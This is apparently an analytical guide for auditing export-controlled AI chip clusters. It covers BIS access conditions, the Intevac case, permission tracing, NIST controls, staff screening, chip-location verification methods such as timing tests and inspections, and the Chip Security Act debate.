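One example condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's Data Center VEU rule banned access by "any national working for or on behalf of" a party on the Entity List. The wording leaves unclear whom the ban covers. Read literally, it may bar a listed company's employee from asking a question to a chatbot that runs on the licensed chips, or from delivering cables to the server hall. The operator's lawyer would argue that it allows both.

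The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been inconsistent about people who only use models. Supplement No. 10 restricted the training of advanced models for many foreign companies, but stated that API access to models and IaaS for inference (running a finished model) were not prohibited. A year later, in the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, BIS counted inference as part of the IaaS that a receiving facility must manage and limit. The November 2026 rule refers, in BIS's words, to "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". It is unclear whether a Chinese company has such access if it sends a billion queries a day to a model someone else runs.

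A workable licence condition would describe the acts it forbids. For example, it could bar the operator from giving a listed party any account that can start, change or stop a program on the licensed chips, or alter the systems that assign, monitor or update them. This wording covers accounts ranging from those on the management controllers to those of users who run jobs. It does not cover people who have only a badge or only a chat window, so the condition needs a separate sentence for each of those groups.

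The condition should also state who keeps each list. If the licence only requires "the data centre" to keep access records, each company that shares control of the chips can assume that another is keeping them.

### Privileges held and privileges used

A breach can show up in the entitlement records, in the session records, or only when an auditor puts the two together.

If a licence forbids accounts for anyone at a certain company, the operator breaks that condition by creating one, even if nobody ever uses it and the session records show nothing. The supercomputer safeguards set a condition of this kind when they barred restricted nationals from having a password or user ID. Part of the January 2026 certification does the same by having the applicant confirm that no prohibited party "will be granted remote access to the items", a statement that an entitlement record is enough to disprove.

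An entitlement list can look normal even when someone is misusing an account. For example, a support engineer with permission to restart servers may use the same account to copy a customer's model, and only the session record would show the copying. A session with no matching entitlement is an audit finding, because either someone bypassed the controls or the list is incomplete.

Who needs a licence under § 744.24 may depend on whether the test counts a customer's quota or its actual use. A Chinese customer with a quota of 1,000 chips, each with a TPP of 16,000, can call on a total of 16,000,000, above the threshold of 12,000,000. If the customer never runs more than 200 chips at once, its use never exceeds 3,200,000. Morrison Foerster says the control applies when "access" exceeds the threshold, which suggests that the quota counts. But the firm also describes the test in terms of the computing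 that a data centre "provides", and an operator could argue that it provides only what the customer uses. Leaving a large unused quota open would be risky until BIS settles the point.

### The Intevac settlement

In 2014 BIS penalised Intevac for, among other things, giving an employee a login. The company, based in Santa Clara, California, supplies machines for making computer hard disks. The case concerned technical drawings and rested on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

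BIS's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc* sets out five charges. The first is that between January and May 2007 Intevac released drawings, blueprints and part numbers to a Russian employee without a licence, by giving him a login and password "that enabled him to view, print, and create attachments". Intevac applied for a licence on 5 June. The next three charges concern 25 June, 12 July and 27 August, when the company stored more controlled files on the same server while its application was pending. BIS granted the licence on 20 September. The fifth charge is for an export to China in May 2010, when an employee of Intevac's Shenzhen subsidiary logged in to the California server and opened an attachment containing controlled technology.

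Intevac had reported the matter itself, and it paid $115,000 to settle all five charges without admitting or denying them. BIS treated the company's failure to prevent further releases after discovering the first ones as an aggravating factor, according to its press release *Bureau of Industry and Security Fines California Company for Illegal Export* (2014).

The order does not mention an access log for the Russian engineer. Wiggin's *Commerce Department Hints at Broadening Export Enforcement*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the settlement agreement never explicitly says he looked at the files. On its theory, BIS could have proved the first charge with an entitlement record, the man's nationality and the classification of the drawings. The China charge is about the opening of a particular file, and a session record is the natural proof of that.

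The three middle charges are the most useful for an auditor of AI chips. On those dates, Intevac put new files where the engineer's existing login could reach them, and nobody gave him a new privilege. A data centre does much the same if it adds 256 licensed chips to a pool that an unapproved account can already use. An account history would not record this, because no account changes, so the auditor also needs a history of what each pool contained.

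Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014) called BIS's approach aggressive. Export Law Blog argued that BIS had "trampled over their own definitions", because handing over a password did not fit the EAR's definition of a release. The case ended in a settlement, so no judge ruled on the argument. BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, and the new version refers to an inspection that actually reveals technology to a foreign person. Granting access might therefore no longer be enough to count as a release.

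Intevac is also not a direct precedent for remote use of chips, because renting computing power does not in itself release any technology. In practice, though, a licence condition can make granting access a breach in itself, with the licensee's agreement. BIS reached the same result in Intevac in 2014, but relied on a contested reading of its rules.

### Working out effective permissions

People get most of their privileges indirectly. An account's effective permissions are everything it can do, whether directly or indirectly. No single screen is likely to show them all, so the auditor will probably need to trace each indirect route.

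An auditor can calculate an account's effective permissions by first listing the account and every group it belongs to, directly or through other groups. The auditor then adds every role or other account that any of these can act as, and repeats both steps until nothing new appears. The effective permissions are all the grants attached to anything in the resulting set, minus any denials that the system enforces. In Amazon's cloud, an explicit denial overrides any grant, whereas the standard role system in Kubernetes has only grants.

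An auditor usually starts from a dangerous privilege and traces back to everyone who can obtain it. Suppose the privilege is the power to decide which customer gets which of the 1,024 chips. The scheduler's administration screen shows eight entries: four named employees, one group and three special accounts.

| Entry on the screen | Who is behind it | New people | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
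| Four named administrators | Four employees | 4 | 4 |
| Group for night operations | Six employees, one of them already counted, and a nested group of nine agency contractors | 14 | 18 |
| Service account that installs updates | Twelve people who can edit its script; seven already counted, the other five all employees | 5 | 23 |
| Shared account for the server maker's support desk | Fifteen technicians who know the password | 15 | 38 |
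| Emergency account | Three duty managers who can open the sealed password, two of them already counted | 1 | 39 |

The eight entries stand for 39 people, and only 15 of them are on the operator's payroll.

Service accounts are the easiest accounts to overlook because programs use them and no person's name is attached. But whoever controls the program can use the account's privileges. In Kubernetes, a person who can start a job in one section of the cluster can generally run it as any service account in that section. Someone whose own role seems to allow little more than starting a small test job may therefore also have the privileges of the update tool.

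If fifteen support staff share an account, a session record can prove that one of them logged in at 03:00 but not which one. Operators can identify the person by keeping the password in a vault that records each withdrawal by name, and by changing the password after every use. Vendor support needs particular care because round-the-clock desks often have staff in several countries. The operator could keep the vendor's account disabled, enable it for one support ticket at a time, and record the session. The ticket, the approval and the recording then give an auditor three records of the same session.

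Emergency accounts let staff log in when the normal login system fails. They should be used so rarely that an auditor can check every use in the year against an incident report. According to NIST's guidance, as reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*, organisations may wish to prohibit shared, emergency and temporary accounts, among others, because of the greater risk. That is good advice for shared accounts, but banning emergency accounts seems unwise for a large cluster, because staff locked out during a failure will improvise a worse way in.

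### Why a yearly snapshot misses temporary grants

A yearly copy of the account list shows only who had access when the copy was made. If a grant lasts *d* days and snapshots are taken every *T* days, on dates unrelated to the grant, the chance that a snapshot catches it is *d*/*T*. For a ten-day grant and a yearly snapshot, the chance is 10/365, or under 3 per cent. Monthly snapshots would raise it to about a third. A yearly snapshot has a 1 in 2,190 chance of catching a vendor's four-hour session. These figures assume that the operator doesn't know the snapshot date in advance, but operators usually do.

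Careful operators now grant administrator privileges on request, for an hour or so at a time, and withdraw them automatically. This is good security practice, but it makes a snapshot of privileges less useful as audit evidence, because the snapshot may show no administrators. The auditor has to ask who is eligible to request the privileges, who approves the requests, and whether software approves some of them without human involvement.

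A history of changes avoids the sampling problem because it records every grant and removal, with the time and the person who made the change. Starting from one full list, an auditor can replay the entries to reconstruct who had which privileges at any moment. Full lists are still useful for checking the history. If a cluster had 212 accounts in January, and the history shows 88 creations and 71 deletions during the year, there should be 229 in December. If the December list has 231, at least two accounts were added without being recorded in the history.

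This check misses an account that was created and deleted if neither event reached the history, because the total still balances. Whether anyone could have removed entries depends on how the operator protects its logs. The replay also needs histories from more than one system, since group memberships are often in the staff directory, role assignments in the scheduler and local accounts on the management controllers. An auditor who replays only the directory's history will get a precise but incomplete answer that omits role assignments and local accounts.

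### The NIST controls that produce these records

Many operators already collect much of this evidence because their customers or insurers expect them to follow a security standard. BIS named NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, as the standard in Supplement No. 10. It groups controls into families, each with a two-letter code. The table explains the controls that matter most for access in plain words and lists the record an auditor could request for each.

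| Control | In plain words | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Decide which kinds of account may exist, approve each one, and close it when the need ends | Approval tickets and the history of changes |
| Role-based access (AC-3(7)) | Attach privileges to a job role and give people the role | Definition of each role and its holders over time |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Give people only the privileges their work needs | Periodic reviews, with the privileges that reviewers removed |
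| Authentication (IA-2 and IA-5) | Make users prove who they are, and manage their passwords, keys and tokens | Register of who received each key or token |
| Audit records (AU-2, AU-3 and AU-12) | Decide which events to log, and record what happened, when, where and who did it | Session and administration logs |
| Physical access (PE-2, PE-3 and PE-8) | Authorise people to enter, control the doors and record visitors | Badge list, door log and visitor log |
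| Outside personnel (PS-7) | Hold contractors and vendors to the same personnel rules | Contract terms and notices of staff who left |

The controls leave many details to the organisation. For example, the text of AC-2 in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* includes a blank for who must approve a new account. An operator can therefore comply with AC-2 even if a sales manager approves accounts for their own customers. The auditor should ask for the completed text, because they can learn little about what staff do from the control's name.

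Some of the add-ons to these controls, which NIST calls enhancements, are more useful for an export audit than the main text. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* quotes an enhancement to AC-2 that requires the organisation to monitor who holds privileged roles and every change to those roles. This produces a history of changes, which a yearly snapshot can't provide. AC-2 itself, as given in *AC-2 Account Management*, also requires a process for changing a shared account's password when somebody leaves the group. An auditor can easily compare the dates of those password changes with the dates on which people left.

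STIGViewer lists one least-privilege enhancement that restricts administrator accounts to specified people or roles, and another that has administrators use an ordinary account for ordinary work. The second also helps auditors. If administrators read email and browse the web from powerful accounts, the privileged sessions run into the thousands and nobody can review them. When those accounts are used only for privileged work, each session should have a reason that somebody can check.

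NIST also lists an enhancement for comparing audit records with physical monitoring. If the audit log shows a login at a server's own keyboard at 02:10 and the door log places nobody in the hall, one of the two records is wrong. Another control covers audit logging across organisations and has an enhancement for preserving a user's identity as a request passes between them. This addresses the problems of the reseller's customers and the single line for a whole directory group, but only if every company in the chain takes part.

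### Staff screening as evidence

A screening file proves that somebody checked a person on a certain date and reached a decision. For an audit, it should contain the documents that established the person's identity, the sanctions lists consulted and their dates, the employment history, the name of the person who decided, and the layers of access that the decision covered. An auditor can easily compare the dates to test whether screening came before access. If an engineer received root access on 3 March and the screening is dated 20 March, the operator gave an unscreened person access for 17 days, even if the result was clean.

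Such files go out of date, since a person who passed in January can be on a sanctions list by June. They also depend heavily on what people say about themselves. An operator in Norway can check a name against a published list, although spellings vary, but it is unlikely to be able to confirm that an applicant did not spend two years at a military institute in another country. Even an accurate file covers only a person's past and cannot show whether they will take a bribe next month. Supplement No. 10 therefore also required a continuing programme to detect insider threats.

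The supplement's specific screening tests applied only to people who could enter the data centre unescorted, so the screening rules did not match the layers of access very closely. Under these rules, a cleaner faced a stricter written standard than a remote administrator who could replace the firmware on all 128 servers. A regulator writing new conditions could base the level of screening on what a person can do to the chips, whether on site or remotely.

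The file also has to show whether each person meets the specific test in the licence. For example, an administrator at a Norwegian operator might be a Chinese citizen who has worked only for European companies. A condition that bars nationals of Country Group D:5, like the one in the supercomputer rules, would exclude her. The work-history test in Supplement No. 10 would not, and her nationality is irrelevant under § 744.24. If the file records only "screening passed", an auditor can't tell which of these tests she passed.

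In the example cluster, 39 people can reassign the chips. The operator can open the files of the 15 it employs, but it depends on a staffing agency and a server maker for the files of the other 24. Unless its contracts entitle it to those files, or at least to a signed list of names and screening dates, an auditor will not be able to establish who most of the 39 people are.

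## Evidence of where the chips are

Account lists and screening files cover the people who can access a cluster. If 200 of its 1,024 chips had gone to a buyer in another country, these records would look much the same, and the new users would not appear in them. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the licensed chips are still at the approved site.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe six ways to get evidence of where chips are. They chose methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could put in place within about a year, partly because BIS lacks the money and staff to check many sites itself. The table shows how they rated each method.

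| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Request to return a random chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
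| Timing test | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are the authors' judgement, not test results. "High" means that state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind shells and professional smuggling brokers would all find a method hard to evade. Yet the authors rate inspections and timing tests high while describing ways around both. An auditor would probably find it more useful to know how a method fails than how it is rated.

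### Shipping documents and inventories

An auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through the documents from the manufacturer to the server hall. The licence should agree with the purchase order, the invoice and the export filing, which is the electronic declaration an exporter makes to the US government before shipping. The auditor then compares these with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the report the warehouse wrote when the goods arrived. Shipping papers usually identify crates or servers, so the auditor also needs the server maker's record of which chips went into which server.

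Chips get harder to trace with each resale. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that will use them, but many go through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald do not think that anyone could trace every chip through this network. They think document checks could serve the narrower purpose of confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Even for this purpose, a moderately resourced smuggler can forge the documents.

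Export filings also record past shipments, which may not match what is in the building today. The general record-keeping rules in part 762 do not require inventory logs, although the Data Center VEU programme did. Without such a log, the auditor has nothing to compare with the chips in the racks.

An auditor can replay an inventory log like an account history, matching serial numbers as well as totals. Chips recorded as leaving the inventory deserve the most attention. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the 1,024-chip cluster would lose about five chips a year. A rate from one centre is only a rough guide, but an operator that reports 60 failures should be able to produce the manufacturer's receipts for 60 returned chips.

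### Inspections and the Super Micro indictment

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends the inspectors its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the receiving logs, and names the people who will accompany the inspectors. In the hall, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the list, and take photographs with the time and place attached. Their report includes every discrepancy and the operator's explanation.

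The sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose 51 of the 1,024 chips, about 5 per cent, are missing. If the inspectors check ten places chosen at random, the chance that they find no chips missing is about 0.95 to the power of ten, or 60 per cent. If they check 60, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. This assumes that the inspectors choose the places themselves and can recognise a genuine chip.

Allegations in a 2026 criminal case cast doubt on the second assumption. US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the alleged scheme involved staging non-working replica servers for inspectors in place of equipment that was already in China. The replicas allegedly carried manufacturer's labels and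 serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed at the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Whatever a court decides, the case shows that a serial number sticker is weak evidence that a chip is present. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have checked every serial number in the hall against the list, found them all, and certified empty boxes. A larger sample would not have helped, because every item would have passed.

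Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of the people they meet with those sent in advance, look for tampered labels, and check that the equipment runs. They also suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming them with attestation from a powered-on chip. The inspector would give the chip a random number to sign with its built-in key, which a replica could not do. The inspector also has to be sure that the reply comes from the machine in front of them and not from a distant one over the network, which they could do by disconnecting the server from outside networks during the test.

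An inspection establishes only where the chips were that day. It also takes a lot of staff time, so the paper suggests reserving inspections for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found something odd.

### Cameras and video walkthroughs

Fixed cameras can cover the months between visits. In arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remotely controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. For a data centre, Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that record the time and place and hold a cryptographic certificate, so that an auditor can tell which device the footage came from. Each camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who covers one is recorded.

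The main worry is that somebody could feed the auditor synthetic video instead of the camera's own picture. Software can now generate convincing video of a server hall in real time. The certificate helps against this if the camera itself signs the footage. Suitable cameras may be hard to find, because the IAEA's purpose-built models are not on general sale, and the authors could not confirm that the commercial model they looked at records location and time in the way they want. They also mention a nuclear verification system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a forger has to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

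In a video walkthrough, an employee of the operator carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see the third rack on the left, have a particular server opened, or have the employee write a code on paper and hold it up. The instructions are unpredictable, so the footage can't be recorded beforehand. A walkthrough needs no permanent equipment, which makes it suitable for a small site or a quick follow-up to a suspicious record. But the auditor still sees only labels and casings. The Super Micro allegations apply to a walkthrough as much as to a visit, so it would be sensible to include a live signature from several of the chips on screen.

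Avellar and Grunewald warn against relying on site checks alone. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on inspecting declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. An auditor who visits only the approved data centre would similarly miss chips held elsewhere.

### Calling back a random chip

A regulator can also require owners to send in chips for inspection. Under one proposal, BIS would keep a register of chip serial numbers and owners, pick a few chips at random, and tell their owners to send them to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would identify each chip and send it back. A chip that arrived late or not at all would trigger an investigation.

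The method tests the chip itself, and the owner cannot prepare because nobody knows which chip BIS will choose. Inspectors also don't have to travel. As with inspections, if 5 per cent of an owner's chips are missing, 12 requests have about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

A returned chip was probably in the country when the request arrived, but it may have come from a different building. Even the country isn't certain, since 48 hours is long enough to fly a parcel between neighbouring states. Avellar and Grunewald would require a well-known courier, partly because its records show where it collected the parcel.

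They expect little disruption because data centres already swap failed chips, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. That may be a little optimistic, because removing one chip from an eight-chip server normally means shutting down the whole server, and a customer in the middle of a long training run will notice. The posts abroad would also need secure storage and people who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. The authors suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

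### How a timing test works

A timing test uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has four steps.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its hardware and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip. Because the number was new, the reply cannot be a recording.
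4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip is at most about 100 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A round trip of 4 ms puts it within about 400 km.

The true distance is nearly always shorter because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign. If signing takes one millisecond, the bound grows by 100 km, so even a landmark inside the data centre could not show that the chip is in the same building. The figure of 200 km also assumes ordinary fibre. To allow for faster links, such as microwave radio, a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a bound of 600 km for 4 ms.

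Suppose the approved site is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 310 km away, measures a round trip of 4 ms to the chip. The chip is then within 400 km of Singapore. That rules out China, which is more than 1,500 km away, but not Singapore itself. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur measures 2 ms, the chip is also within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore. The remaining area still includes much of western Malaysia and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. More landmarks would shrink the area, but not to a single address. If the licence names a building, the auditor needs an inspection or a camera to confirm that the chip is there.

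The evidence is also one-sided, because anyone can delay a reply but nobody can make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A short response time therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a long one proves hardly anything about its location. For example, a chip in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen could both reply to Singapore in 60 ms, the first because of a congested line and the second because of distance. Landmarks normally repeat the test and keep the shortest time. A chip that never replies quickly, or doesn't reply at all, needs an explanation.

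Avellar and Grunewald point out that evaders might also shorten the delay by using fast private lines. This could deceive a verifier who estimates location by comparing a reply with typical internet delays, but not one who relies only on the physical limit. Someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. As remedies, Avellar and Grunewald propose a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a register that ties each chip to a place.

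They cite an earlier study's estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks, which is small compared with chip makers' profits. But the test works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it provides no information about chips that disappear between the factory and the server hall. It also locates only the chips, and the people using them may be on another continent.

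### Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

The signature in step 2 proves only that a device holding the chip's key replied. If somebody extracted the key and copied it to another device at the approved site, that device would pass every test while the real chip ran elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protection of this private key the main security issue for remote location checks.

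The security of the keys is debatable. On Nvidia's chips, they belong to the company's confidential computing system. According to Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, that system was not built to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a smuggler has for as long as they hold the chip. Extracting a key would probably take specialised laboratory equipment and a lot of skill, so a state-backed buyer is a more realistic worry than a small broker.

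Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the physical differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip. Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. A random seed changes the conditions of each race, so a fingerprint from one seed can't be reused for another. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip.

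They tried this on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs for each, and used most of the runs as the reference set. The program identified the right chip from a single new run 98.8 per cent of the time. It identified every chip when it could use the better of two runs, although the sample was so small that the true rate could be as low as 98.5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested far larger numbers of chips, or how years of use, transport and temperature changes affect a fingerprint.

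For measuring distance, the bigger obstacle is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An evader who ran the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this danger. Their method will need a much faster program before it can replace a key in a timing test. It might be useful sooner as an identity check during an inspection, where a few seconds make no difference.

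### Trials in 2026 and Nvidia's software

Published results are still limited. Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary" prototype of the timing test worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no figure for its accuracy. Dorsey (2026) also cites a demonstration on H100s in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has a protected area for code and keys that could support location checks.

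*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the best measurements, made on rented chips without special privileges. The tests measured delays from public internet probes at known positions. For an Nvidia B200, 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest probe measured a delay of 0.79 ms, which by itself puts the machine within 79 km of that probe. For an older V100, the nearest usable probe gave a bound of 298 km, and the combined measurements placed the machine within 270 km of the data centre the provider had named.

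A third test had no nearby landmarks. The machine was supposedly in Sofia, and the tightest bound was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay timed the network connection to the host and separately identified the chip by the pattern of delays inside it, rather than by a key held in the chip. They then combined both measurements in one certificate. They argue that this delay fingerprint prevents a machine elsewhere from answering in the chip's place. That seems too strong, because putting two measurements in the same certificate does not prove that they came from the same machine. The distance applies to the chip only if the landmark times the chip's own reply. They also acknowledge that their hosts were cooperative. A hostile host could refuse to run the program.

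Nvidia has built its own location tracking software for AI chips. The software is optional and customers install it themselves, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. It uses the chip's confidential computing features and does not rely on GPS. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that it estimates the country from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and was to be available first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia calls it Fleet Intelligence and markets it mainly as a tool for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet of chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

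A smuggler will not install optional software that reports his location, but BIS could make installation a condition of the licence for licensed sites and have the results sent to an auditor as well as to the operator. The auditor could then look for chips that fail to report. If the licence covers 1,024 chips and 1,001 report from Malaysia, the auditor knows which 23 serial numbers to ask about.

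### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on the location of exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill to do this, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from the law taking effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Read literally, the requirement does not apply to chips that are already installed and stay with the same user for the same purpose.

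Location signals are only one of the options under the Chip Security Act, which is often described as a tracking law. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by companies headquartered in the United States that keep secure control of the chips, timing tests with landmark servers, and other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. Either a certificate from the operator's own management or a signed reply from the chip could therefore satisfy the law, although the signed reply is much stronger evidence. An auditor told that a site "complies with the Act" should ask which option it used.

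Rehman mainly objects to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the operator can move things before the inspectors come. She is right about the risk, but the wording permits surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations.

The Act's other duties could also produce evidence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, chipmakers would have to report when their products may have gone to restricted parties. Huizenga's related draft amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) begins with a study of ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" suggests an interest in remote use as well as smuggling.

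The Act's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would include it and two other chip bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

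A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. These requirements very likely come from the Chip Security Act, although the article does not call them by that name. A former White House official told the reporters that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would give something like § 744.24 a statutory basis. The bill was not law as of 8 December, though the House could vote on it that week, and its tracking provisions may differ from the committee's text of March.

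### The dispute over tracking and hidden access

Chip companies object first that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and who co-sponsored the Act, disagrees. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's own software is better evidence than the conversation. It shows that a rough country-level check is feasible on chips whose owners cooperate, but not whether the check would work if they didn't.

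A more serious objection, made in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that built-in location checks would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit, in allied countries as well as in the United States. The industry association says that rushing such features into law could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

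China's authorities share the suspicion, and its cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Nvidia vehemently denied this, and repeated when it announced the location software that its processors have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" (PC Guide, *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*). In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

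A location check needs very little access. The chip signs a random number and sends it back, and nobody has to read the customer's data or be able to switch anything off. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts have confirmed such checks are possible without compromising the chips.

But the suspicion has some basis in what American politicians have proposed. The bill that Foster described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* would have required regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, which is effectively a kill switch. A buyer in China cannot easily tell whether a firmware update contains only the harmless function. Any added code that communicates over the network can also have bugs, even if it was written with good intentions.

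A regulator could address much of this by requiring only location data, excluding any power to disable chips, and publishing the protocol so that customers' own engineers can examine it. That would probably not satisfy Beijing. This matters in practice now that BIS considers licences for H200-class chips in China itself, where the government may press an operator to refuse the software. If the operator refused, the auditor would have to rely on documents and site visits, and the visits also require Chinese permission.

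## Evidence of who the remote customers are and where they connect from

An auditor who has found all 1,024 chips in the approved hall still doesn't know who is using them. The auditor also has to establish where each person connects from, where the customer is incorporated, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. These facts are easily confused, but the auditor needs different records to prove each one, and a licence may depend on any of them.

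### One session and three places

Suppose the cluster is in Malaysia and has two large customers. Lion Analytics, incorporated in Singapore, rents 900 of the chips, and its engineers log in from an office in Singapore. Its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hangzhou. The connection log shows no link to China, but all 900 chips count towards the threshold in § 744.24 because the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

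The other customer is a Danish drug company with a Danish parent. One of its chemists logs in from a hotel in Shanghai, so the log shows a Chinese address, but her session does not count towards the threshold. The session might still breach a licence that bars connections from China, and if she downloads controlled software there, the download may be an export. An auditor who looked only for Chinese addresses would report the chemist and miss Lion.

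The place of incorporation is the easiest of the three facts to prove and often the least useful. Alibaba Group, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Headquarters can be harder to prove, because a company may have its registered office in one country while its senior managers work in another. A licence should state which of these counts, or the operator will rely on whichever document is easiest to get.

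People can also travel to where the chips are. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If the engineers logged in locally, an accurate connection log would show only Malaysian addresses.

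### Where a connection comes from

Every connection reaches the data centre from an IP address, the number to which the network sends replies. Public registries show which organisation holds a block of addresses, and commercial databases estimate where each address is in use. For an ordinary home or office line, the estimated country is usually right, but the city is less reliable. Phone networks and large offices often put many users behind one address, so the network's owner can't tell which user it was unless the log also records the port number and exact time.

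The main weakness of an IP address as evidence is that it belongs to the last machine that forwarded the traffic, and users can choose that machine. With a virtual private network (VPN), an engineer in Shenzhen can appear to be in Singapore for a few dollars a month. Some services route traffic through ordinary household connections, which makes the disguise harder to detect. An address is therefore good evidence of location only for users with no reason to hide it. A Chinese address in the log is still worth asking about, since few people would fake one to get into a cluster that restricts Chinese customers.

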